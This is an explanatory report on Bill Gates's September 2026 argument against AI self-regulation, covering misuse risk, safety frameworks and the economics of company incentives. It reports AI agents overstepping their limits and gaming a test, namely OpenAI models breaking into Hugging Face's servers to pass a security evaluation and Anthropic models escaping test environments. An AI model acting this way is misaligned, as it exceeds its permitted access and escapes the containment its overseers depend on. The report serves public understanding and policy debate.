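# Bill Gates's case against AI self-regulation: the Meet the Press interview of September 2026 and the evidence for its claims

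## The interview and the events that led to it

On Sunday 27 September 2026 the American network NBC aired an interview with Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, on its weekly political interview programme, *Meet the Press*. Gates told the presenter, Kristen Welker, that self-regulation by the companies developing artificial intelligence is not enough, that people using AI with ill intent could cause deaths on the scale of a billion, and that Congress must pass legislation. *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (Reuters, 2026) led with the call for a law, while *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in Fortune, gave more space to the warning about mass killing.

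Gates is 70. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 and has spent much of the last few decades working on global health and inequality through his foundation. He argues that this background suits him to the subject because he knows the industry and no longer runs a company for profit. He also concedes that he may be a flawed messenger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He is very rich, and in 2000 a federal court found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it. His reputation also suffered in early 2026, when the release of Jeffrey Epstein's emails renewed attention to Gates's dealings with the sex offender, and in June he testified for six hours before a House committee. Gates's expertise is in software rather than biology, so his claim about a billion deaths needs support from people who study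 pathogens and weapons.

### The main terms

The argument is mostly about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Someone who pays for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and picks the strongest model available is using one, or something close to one. The software that corrects spelling on a phone is not a frontier model. Because frontier models are general-purpose, one that can help a student with chemistry homework can also help someone who intends harm, and the company that sells it cannot always tell the two customers apart.

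An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). If someone asks for the cheapest Friday train to Chicago, an ordinary chatbot will suggest where to look, while an agent will open the railway's website, compare the fares and buy the ticket. If the agent makes a mistake, the customer ends up with the wrong ticket rather than just bad advice.

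*Self-regulation* means that companies set, check and enforce their own safety rules, with no legal duty to do so. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its safety charter to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. It removed the pledge in February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. That may be correct, but Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to remove the pledge, and critics of self-regulation object to companies having that freedom.

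*Government oversight* means that the law sets safety duties, and a public body checks that they are met and can enforce them. For the restaurant, this is the role of the health inspector, who can inspect the kitchen and close it. No US federal law regulated AI models in September 2026, as The Straits Times noted.

*Safeguards* are measures that stop or detect dangerous use of a model. One is refusal, as when a chatbot declines to write an email impersonating somebody's bank. Others are filters that block certain questions or answers, monitoring that flags accounts after repeated suspicious requests, and limits on who may use a model. Companies already use such measures under self-regulation. Gates wants the law to require them, and wants politicians and law enforcement to have a say in their design.

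*Misuse* is harm done by people who use an AI system for a bad purpose, such as a scammer who gets a chatbot to write a fake email from a bank. *Loss of control* is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of its developers and users. A minor example is an AI agent that is asked to tidy an inbox and deletes a year of emails the user wanted to keep.

Loss of control does not require malice or rebellion by the machine, although the word "rogue", which headlines used all summer, suggests both. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, objected to the word in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In his view, the OpenAI agent that broke into another company in July had done what its operators asked, by cheating. His objection to the word is fair, but the case still fits the definition of loss of control, because OpenAI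 wanted its models to pass a test and did not want them to break into another company's servers to do it.

### Why Gates puts misuse first

Gates regards misuse as the imminent risk and loss of control as the longer-term one, and Osmonbekov reports that Gates thinks misuse outweighs loss of control. Gates is talking mainly about a person or small group using a frontier model to help kill a great many people, whereas much of the public alarm in September 2026 was about machines escaping their makers.

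Judging the two dangers requires different evidence. The risk of misuse depends on how much a model helps a would-be attacker, how many such people there are, and what other obstacles they face. These facts have little bearing on the risk of loss of control, which depends on how models behave when nobody has asked them for anything harmful.

Misuse and loss of control also call for different remedies. Someone worried about misuse wants to know who is asking a model for what, which is why Gates told NBC that authorities need records of how people use these systems. Being able to shut a model down helps little if no one has noticed that a customer is using it to plan an attack. For loss of control, shutting the model down is a more natural response, along with better containment during tests and slower development. Slower development does less to prevent misuse if the dangerous abilities are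 already on sale, and Gates believes they are. Two days after the broadcast, he told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that AI can already empower a bioterrorist.

The separation is not perfect, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is a hazard whether a criminal gives it orders or it goes too far on an innocent task. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) concluded from the July break-in that current models can carry out complex, multi-step cyber operations, particularly when someone has removed the safeguards. That lesson applies to both cases, since OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards for the test and a criminal would try to do the same.

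### July and August 2026

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets, during a security test. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) includes most of the positions people took over the following two months. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the break-in a warning shot and a reason to stop making models smarter, which he thought would probably take global collaboration. Zahra Timsah, who heads a company that sells AI governance software, wanted developers to test and contain their systems more thoroughly before the public gets access. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was calmer, saying that people have launched cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed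 and that the abilities that let a model attack a system also let it analyse threats and build defences.

Thickstun also questioned OpenAI's motives. The company was working towards a stock market listing, and he said investors hear its stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. Gates makes nearly the opposite complaint. In the interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in August, he said executives who are very worried in private keep quiet in public because frank talk would make it harder to raise the next round of money. Both could be right about different dangers. An investor may be impressed by a model that outwits its testers, and much less so by one that helps somebody make a virus. In either case, a company's statements about the danger of its products are weak evidence of how dangerous they are.

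About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). At the end of July, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry asked the US government to back a joint effort by developers to build the most powerful models more slowly, The Straits Times reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them. In August, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls.

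Gates entered the debate on 26 August with an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his website, which covered lost jobs, weapons and control. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* quotes him as saying that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI advances globally, but did not think it would happen. He was more critical of the voluntary measures that the White House and industry leaders were then developing. He repeated his objection to self-regulation on NBC about a month later, by which time the subject had become much bigger news, largely because of one resignation.

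### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He now accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". MPR News reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

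Coxon accused the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence and designs and trains its own successors with little human involvement. He predicted that AI systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts on safety were genuine and that its staff understood the stakes. But in his account, they believe that nobody else will act responsibly, and conclude that they must get there first, whatever the risk. If every leading company reasons this way, the race continues even if all of them are sincere. Coxon concluded that no company can responsibly develop AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Gates reaches much the same conclusion, though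 he worries chiefly about misuse, while Coxon's concern was loss of control.

Coxon's resignation carries some weight because he had worked inside both companies and gave up a job at one of them shortly before its expected stock market listing. But he offered a judgement, and the news reports describe no internal document or test result behind it. He did not answer the Associated Press's requests for comment.

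Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), replied that he agreed with Coxon. Hubinger still worked at the company, and his reply probably did as much for Coxon's credibility as anything in the original posts. He put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10% over the next decade. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system surpassing human abilities would obey its creators. He added that the risk from current models was low. This fits fairly well with Gates's ordering, in which loss of control is the later danger, but it doesn't show that misuse is the imminent one.

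### The calls for a slowdown, and Trump's answer

Politicians and company heads responded within weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to suspend AI development until the government creates a federal regulator. Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of the most capable models. On 15 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that capabilities, alignment, monitoring and safety have to progress together, and that the industry might need to slow its training of such models. By the day of Gates's interview, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all called for slower development, which Reuters described as a rare show of unity among rivals.

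If five companies agreed to train their models more slowly without a law requiring it, that would be self-regulation, and any of them could leave the agreement, as Anthropic left its pledge. Gates was asking for something each company would have to do whether or not its rivals did. The chief executives' statements still helped his case, because a warning is harder to dismiss as an outsider's ignorance when the people running the companies are asking to go slower.

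Before the interview aired, President Donald Trump had publicly called the demands for new AI laws a "hoax". He and other opponents of regulation argued that restrictions would give China the lead. In June, however, he had signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release.

Gates answered him directly on *Meet the Press*, saying that the danger was not a hoax and that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry. He also said he wanted to meet Trump and hoped his lifetime in the field would add something to what the president was hearing from others. Reuters, citing Axios, reported that Amodei was due to have dinner with Trump at the White House that same Sunday.

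## What Gates said and how his view of AI changed

NBC taped the interview in advance and released extracts on Friday 25 September, two days before the broadcast. In the extract that made the headlines, Gates said AI certainly has the power to "drive events that, you know, cause a billion deaths". In the Axios article *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, Scribner (2026) introduced the remark as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but Gates didn't go that far. A billion people is about an eighth of the world's population, and Gates added that it is "pretty hard to get to 100%", which seems to mean that killing everybody would be difficult.

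Gates also didn't say that the deaths will happen. He described what AI is powerful enough to do and gave no probability or date, although Leeman (2026) called the remark a prediction in *Trump Says Bill Gates Loves AI*, a report for the news site Mediaite. The remark is bolder than a forecast in one respect, because Gates used the present tense and spoke of the latest AI tools. He was therefore talking about models that people could use in September 2026, and researchers can check how much those models help an attacker.

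Gates said there has "never been a weapon as powerful" as people with ill intent who have the latest AI tools. In *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*, Chen (2026) reported for Engadget that Gates considers such people the more present danger. In *Bill Gates Suggests He's the Man to Convince Donald Trump to Regulate AI*, a sceptical piece for Gizmodo, McKay (2026) noted that Gates stopped short of warning about a machine rebellion, an idea that, in McKay's view, many AI executives promote.

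Gates sometimes talks as if he were worried that AI will rebel. The Jerusalem Post's *AI could 'kill billions' if used by bad actors, Bill Gates warns* quotes him as saying that people have created "an intelligent species" that already outdoes them in many ways. But he said the danger came from people who use AI with bad intentions. The two ideas are consistent only if a system can be very clever without having aims of its own, or at least without acting on them yet.

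Gates said, "No one thinks self-regulation is enough." Taken literally, this is false. Two days later Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" in the industry, though he also suggested an oversight committee of about ten people. McKay also cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had recently said on a podcast that AI firms should mitigate their own risks, though firms can do that whether or not the law regulates them. Gates probably meant that nobody who takes the danger seriously thinks self-regulation is enough. That claim is fairer, but it won't persuade Trump, who disputes the danger itself.

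Gates wanted politicians and law enforcement to help decide on safeguards and monitoring, and Reuters quotes him as saying that this "has to be a required thing". He also said that a kill switch, a way to shut a model down in an emergency, is not enough, a point NBC used in the title of its full video. He answered Trump's charge by saying, "It's not a hoax at all." Bloomberg's *Bill Gates Says Trump Is Wrong to Hold Out Against AI Safeguards* (2026) reports that he also rejected the argument that China would refuse such safeguards, saying that all countries should want them.

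### Where "insane" comes from

In August, about a month before the NBC interview, Semafor quoted Gates as saying, "This is crazy. This is insane." People often attach the word "insane" to the interview itself, but the accounts of the broadcast by Scribner, McKay and Leeman do not contain it. He may have said it elsewhere in the interview, but Semafor's August report is the source to cite for the quotation. The strongest language in the coverage of the interview is "completely irresponsible", a phrase in Chen's headline that Gates applied to AI without safeguards.

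The mistake only slightly misrepresents his opinion. His most scornful comment on self-regulation, also from August, was about the White House's plan for voluntary measures. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he asked in the interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. "No, thanks!" He said he was in a "state of shock" that there was not more urgency. He made the same case on NBC in milder words.

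### From 2023 to early 2026

Gates had been much calmer three years earlier. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In April Fortune (2023) reported Gates's objection that enforcement of the pause would have large gaps. It was also unclear which projects would count as more powerful than GPT-4, so a company could have signed the letter and continued training its models.

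Gates already feared the misuse of AI in 2023. That May, Fortune (2023) covered an ABC interview in which he said he was "scared" of AI falling into the wrong hands and that US regulators were failing to keep up. He still opposed a pause because he did not think anyone could simply stop the technology.

By July he was playing down the fears of doom, as Pringle (2023) reported, also for Fortune. That month he published an essay, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, which compared AI to cars. After the first crashes, he wrote, governments brought in speed limits, safety standards and licences rather than banning driving. He meant the comparison to reassure, but in making it he already assumed that someone would pass laws, since speed limits are mandatory. In September 2023, after a closed meeting between senators and more than 20 technology leaders, he called AI's potential "limitless"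 and said that realising it would require government, companies and civil society to work together. TheCable's *AI is limitless but needs regulations to minimise risks, says Bill Gates* presented this as a call for regulation, although a call to work together is much vaguer than a call for legal duties.

A year later, an interviewer asked Gates whether companies were doing enough to safeguard AI, almost exactly the question he answered on *Meet the Press* in 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates compares regulating AI to moderating free speech and ‘crazy stuff’* (2024), he replied that there was a debate between wanting the United States to get ahead and taking the time to do it right. Unlike in the 2026 interview, he did not take a side.

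Gates became more specific about the biological threat in January 2026. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported, he recalled his 2015 TED talk, in which he had warned that the world was not ready for a pandemic. He now saw an even greater risk than a natural pandemic: that a non-government group would use "open source AI tools" to design a biological weapon. He wrote this eight months before the NBC interview and six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the events of the summer cannot have caused his fear of bioterrorism.

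The January letter also complicates what he said in September. Anyone can download an open-source model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what they ask it. Monitoring by OpenAI or Anthropic would catch a terrorist who uses ChatGPT or Claude but miss one who uses a downloaded model.

### The essay of August 2026

Gates's public tone changed with his August essay. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire called it a surprise twist from a man who had spent more than five decades impatient for the future to arrive. He was still enthusiastic, telling GeekWire that this is "a mind-blowing time" for a curious person and saying of productivity that "we are in heaven". But he was now also deeply concerned about where the technology was going, how fast it was moving and how little the world was doing to prepare.

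Gates's main argument, as Axios summarizes it, is that AI is advancing faster than governments and society are preparing for its consequences. The consequences he lists include the loss of whole categories of white-collar and blue-collar jobs, more fraud, and more deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people). He expects attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to require less skill. He thinks AI will make it easier to engineer a deadly new disease and could let governments kill without a human taking part in the decision. He also worries about systems that people struggle to control and about how children will grow up.

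He predicts "one of the most turbulent times in human history", according to Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI*, and believes the transition will be rough even if governments handle it well. The same page compares the problem, as he sees it, to climate change and nuclear proliferation, which no country can solve alone. In his view, AI could become "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice", depending on the choices people make now. Scribner also quotes him as saying that there is a very high chance of a net negative outcome "on the current course and speed".

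That last judgement is the clearest change from his 2023 view. "Manageable" suggested that the usual process of trial, accident and regulation would be good enough, but Gates now thinks it is too slow. At the end of the essay, quoted in Fortune (2026), he calls for governments to build new institutions "before unemployment rises sharply, communities are hurting, and public trust has eroded". Countries could spend decades learning from car crashes, but he doesn't think they can do that with AI. The first accident involving an engineered disease, for example, might be enormous.

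In the essay, Gates still expects great benefits from AI. For example, it could help people get the government services they are entitled to sooner, starting with those who depend most on the safety net. He argues that small conveniences like this would be profound when millions of people have them. Gates wants AI to spread, unlike people who want to stop it. In the week before the broadcast, he announced a coalition for global access to AI. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion towards such access, with a focus on education, health and agriculture, according to 94.5 WPTI's *Bill Gates Says AI Development Needs Federal Regulation* (2026). Around the same time, he was calling for government action within 12 to 18 months, mainly because of unemployment and inequality.

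### What changed and what did not

Some of Gates's apparent change of mind is a change of emphasis. He feared AI in the wrong hands in 2023 and still did in 2026. In 2023 he doubted that anyone could enforce a pause, and in August 2026 he still did not expect a global slowdown, though he was by then open to one. His view of whether slowing down is desirable has changed much more than his view of whether it is feasible.

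Gates's views changed most about AI companies. In 2023 he saw them as partners of government, in 2024 he declined to judge whether they were doing enough, and by August 2026 the idea of leaving safety to them astonished him.

The reason he gives most often is the speed of AI's progress. "Most of society is still not aware of how quickly it's moving," he said in September, in CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*. In that interview he attributed Trump's opinions to this general lack of awareness, which is more polite than alleging bad faith and leaves room for the president to change his mind. In August he also complained that people were "attacking the person who's the most open about the downsides", referring to Amodei, whose warnings had put him at odds with the White House, the Pentagon and much of the technology industry.

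These are reasons to act quickly, and they apply to lost jobs at least as well as to weapons. But they provide little evidence of how much a model can help somebody make a pathogen. Gates needs a different kind of evidence from society's slowness to notice AI to support his claim about a billion deaths.

### After the broadcast

On 29 September Yamiche Alcindor of NBC News asked Trump about Gates's warning. "Now he's not saying that anymore," Trump replied. When Alcindor pointed out that Gates had said it on Sunday, Trump answered that he didn't care what Gates had said then, because on Monday Gates "actually went the opposite". Leeman, who reported the exchange, cites no statement by Gates that matches this description.

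Gates's later public statements contradict Trump's account. His conversation with Ezra Klein, in which he warned about bioterrorism, came out on the day Trump spoke. A day later Osmonbekov quoted him as calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near". He was still warning about AI in October, when Jake Tapper interviewed him for CNN. Gates did not withdraw his warning, though he may well have said something positive about AI that Monday, given how much good he expects from it, and Trump may have remembered only that part.

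By 11 October he was calling AI more dangerous than cars, planes and drugs, according to TMZ's *Bill Gates Warns A.I. Is Most Dangerous Technology Ever, Wants Trump Meeting* (2026). In 2023 he had used cars as an example of a danger that society learned to live with. The new comparison is better as an argument against self-regulation than as a measure of danger. Governments test or license all of these products, and very few people would let an airline certify its own aircraft or a drug company approve its own medicines. That argument holds even if AI is no more dangerous than the other products.

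### His financial interests

Gates has a stake in AI. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023, and Gates had been working with OpenAI since 2016, as Pringle reported. At a White House dinner in September 2025, he acknowledged that Nadella's good work at Microsoft was helping to multiply "all the wonderful money" he was giving away. He said he still spent some time on his first career "because AI is so phenomenal". Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) published his actual words because somebody had circulated the video with fake audio.

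Critics have used these ties against him. Dragu (2026) contrasted Gates's warning with his connections to AI money in *Bill Gates Joins Regulation Chorus Despite Ties to AI Funding*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American. Dragu also described him as a tycoon who had "moonlit as an alarmist climatologist and vaccinologist", so part of the complaint is that Gates has raised alarms before on subjects outside his training.

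It isn't clear whether Gates's financial interest favours strict AI rules. If they slowed the sale of AI, Microsoft would probably be worth less and Gates would have less to give away, so he would be arguing against his own interest, which counts in his favour. But rules can also protect large companies, because Microsoft can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small competitor can't. Talk of danger can also work as advertising, as John Thickstun said of OpenAI. Examining who would bear the costs of the rules Gates proposes would settle the question. His motives would matter more if his case rested on his word alone, but most of it can be judged on other evidence.

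The foundation's $1 billion pledge to bring AI to schools, clinics and farms also gives Gates a reason to believe that the technology is safe enough to distribute. Because he issued the warning anyway, it is hard to dismiss him as an enemy of AI. Funding AI while warning about it commits him to the view that the world can have wide access and adequate safeguards at the same time, which not everyone who shares his fears would accept.

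### His influence, and Jeffrey Epstein

Gates hopes to persuade Trump, which will depend on Gates's standing as well as his arguments. Gates has said that his past relationship with Epstein may reduce his influence, and McKay gives that relationship almost as much space as the interview. Gates met Epstein dozens of times, and his former wife, Melinda French Gates, has called the connection a major factor in their 2021 divorce. Warren Buffett, a close friend of Gates since 1991, had reportedly cut off contact with him by the spring of 2026.

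This affects who will listen to Gates and gives opponents of regulation an easy way to change the subject, but it has no bearing on whether AI can help a terrorist.

McKay's other objection is more practical. Gates has tried to persuade Trump before. In August 2025 he met the president to argue against cuts to American funding for health programmes abroad, and later that year he told Politico that Trump "clearly cares about these issues". At the White House dinner that September, he also spoke of working with Trump on curing and even eradicating diseases. The administration went on cutting health aid. Gates has access to Trump but a poor record of persuading him, and he knew far more about health aid than he does about AI weapons.

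### What he knows and what he infers

Gates has funded work on infectious disease for decades, and he correctly warned in 2015 that the world was unprepared for a pandemic. That record deserves some weight on how badly governments would cope with an outbreak. It is much weaker evidence about the earlier steps of using a model to design a pathogen, making it and releasing it, because Gates has no special knowledge of how often such attempts fail.

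McKay objects that nobody has yet shown that worst cases such as AI-generated plagues are plausible, and this objection applies to Gates. McKay also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, who said that exaggerated stories of an AI apocalypse are "enticing to a certain childish style of thinking" common among staff at the leading AI companies. That remark fits Gates less well, because his scenario needs a human attacker and leaves most of humanity alive.

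Gates has a stronger basis for his views on software. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*, he described challenging OpenAI in 2022 to train a model to pass an advanced high-school biology exam. He expected the work to take two or three years, but the team finished in a few months. He saw this firsthand, which helps explain why he talks so much about speed. Passing the exam shows only that a model can answer questions about biology, which is far from helping a beginner grow a virus in a laboratory.

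Gates may be most useful as a source on what executives say privately. He could have heard the worry he described in August directly from them. He said they kept quiet in public because they needed to raise money, which may be his own interpretation, though it is informed by his long experience running a technology company. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but the heads of five companies called for slower development in September, which supports his report that people at the top were worried. Their call also showed that the need to raise money does not always keep executives silent, at least once a resignation like Coxon's has made the subject impossible to avoid.

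If Gates is right that executives play down the dangers of AI to please investors, their companies have the same reason to spend less on preventing those dangers.

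## Why companies may do too little for safety, and what they have done

A company that releases a dangerous AI model keeps the revenue, but most of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who never bought anything from it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The usual example is a factory that saves the cost of disposal by dumping waste into a river, which leaves people downstream with dirty water. This can happen without any malice if the factory's owners consider only their own costs.

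Competition makes the problem worse. If one company spends three extra months testing a model, a rival may take its customers in the meantime, and if the rival's model is just as dangerous, the public gains little from the wait. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Technology workers gave a similar reason in July when they asked the US government to support slower development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

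Customers could correct this by paying more for safer models, but they can't tell which models are safer. Any company can say it has tested its product thoroughly, and outsiders can't see the tests. A careful company therefore has trouble charging more for a safer model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to companies' confidential information, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework".

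### A worked example

Suppose a firm worth $500 billion can release a model now or spend a few more months making it safer. (All the numbers here are invented.) Releasing now earns the firm an extra $1 billion and adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is the chance multiplied by the damage, or $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. That is less than the $1 billion it would earn, so it releases the model.

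Nobody could know the 1-in-1,000 figure precisely, but the result doesn't depend much on it. The firm gains from the release whenever the chance of disaster is below 1 in 500, while society gains only if it is below 1 in 10,000. Between those two figures, the release is good for the firm and bad for everyone else. The gap would be wider for the disaster Gates describes, since $10 trillion is only $10,000 for each of a billion deaths, and US agencies use more than $10 million per death when they weigh safety rules.

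The same arithmetic applies to spending on safety. Suppose the firm could pay $0.6 billion for a safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Society's expected loss would fall by $9.9 billion, far more than the safeguard costs. But the firm's own expected loss would fall by slightly less than $0.5 billion, so the firm would save money by doing without it.

Liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for the damage, does little to deter the firm in this case. The firm would owe $10 trillion but go bankrupt after paying $500 billion, which it stood to lose anyway. Liability works better for smaller disasters. If a release adds a 1-in-100 chance of $200 billion in damage, a firm that must pay for it faces an expected cost of $2 billion, enough to make it delay a release it would otherwise go ahead with.

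Compulsory insurance can do more. If the law made the firm insure the first $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $1 billion. Added to the $0.5 billion the firm already risks, the premium would bring the cost of early release to $1.5 billion, more than the release earns. If the firm bought the safeguard, the premium would fall to $10 million and the release would be profitable again. Insuring a tenth of the damage is therefore enough to make the firm buy a safeguard it would otherwise refuse. But it would be hard to find an insurer who could pay out $1 trillion, or estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

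Reputation matters most for failures that are fairly common and easy to see. If early release also brings a 1-in-20 chance of an embarrassing accident that costs $12 billion in lost business, the firm's expected cost rises by $0.6 billion, to $1.1 billion, and it waits. But the $10 trillion disaster would already destroy the firm, so the threat to its reputation gives it no further reason to avoid one. Reputation also has no effect on accidents that nobody hears about.

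The example is unfair to companies in two ways. It leaves out their customers, who may gain much more from an early release than they pay for it. If the model helped someone find a cure several months sooner, and the public benefit exceeded $9 billion, releasing early would be right for society too. The example also assumes that the firm cares only about money, although its executives and their families would live through the disaster like everyone else. For these reasons, it makes sense to look at how companies have behaved before accepting the theory.

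### The case for self-regulation

AI companies know their products better than any regulator does. Their staff see a model months before the public and can change a filter in an afternoon, while changing a law may take years. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for technical expertise and the ability to adapt quickly.

A good voluntary practice can also spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026), and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such documents. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better *classifiers*, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers,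 to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these on in May 2025 as part of a wider set of protections. Congress would have had much less experience to draw on if it had tried to write detailed rules in 2023.

The most developed proposal for keeping these advantages comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed an American standards body for frontier models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an organisation funded by the brokerage industry that oversees brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

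Under Hassabis's plan, the body would set benchmarks that define a frontier model. At first, companies with frontier models would voluntarily submit new models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-up and university models below the frontier would be exempt. Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

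Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year and that the heads of the other major companies agreed with the general direction (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman also favoured outside testing of frontier models before release. By then, three of the people best placed to defend pure self-regulation had stopped defending it, which makes Gates's remark that nobody thinks it is enough seem less exaggerated.

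Although people describe FINRA as a self-regulatory organisation, Hassabis's plan would become government oversight once the tests were mandatory and a federal agency supervised them. It would deal with part of the problem in the worked example, because a firm could no longer release a model just because it expected to gain more than it lost. But the companies being tested would provide most of the testing body's money and help design its first tests. Hassabis wants independent experts on the board and, later, tests that the companies can't see in advance. How well the plan worked would depend on how soon that happened.

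The plan also would not cover models that companies don't intend to release, because its review takes place 30 days before release. Before Hassabis published the plan, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

### How a safety framework works

The leading companies make most of their voluntary promises on extreme risks in their *safety frameworks*, the published rules on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. A framework usually centers on an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, the company will add stronger filters and better protection against theft before releasing it.

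The company first names the dangers it will look for and, for each one, describes an ability that would call for more protection. It then tests its models for these abilities during development and before release. If a model has one of them, the company must put the matching safeguards in place. If it can't, the framework should require it to stop. Anthropic's former pledge to halt development was a promise of this kind, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

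If-then commitments are appealing because they require little of a company until the danger arrives. Companies and critics who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. But the company has to keep its commitment just when stopping is most expensive, because a model that crosses a threshold is probably also one that customers want.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written safety commitments of twelve companies on 65 criteria, taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company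 could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best commitment that any of the twelve had already made on each criterion.

The most important weakness they found is vague wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider", which make a commitment hard to break. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, whose job in other industries is to check that managers follow the rules even when doing so is expensive.

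### How well companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines companies' conduct, because a company may ignore a well-written promise or be careful in practice despite a poor framework. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities and to share information about risks. Wang and colleagues broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had done what it said.

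The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, did worst with 13%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting their *model weights*, the trained parameters that make up a model, and eleven scored zero. This matters for misuse because someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

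A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have acted. A sensible company won't publish everything about how it guards its model weights, and some of the 16 companies mostly don't develop their own models. Overall, the companies may therefore have done better than 53%. But outsiders can't tell, which is the information problem from the economic argument, and the White House had set up no way to find out.

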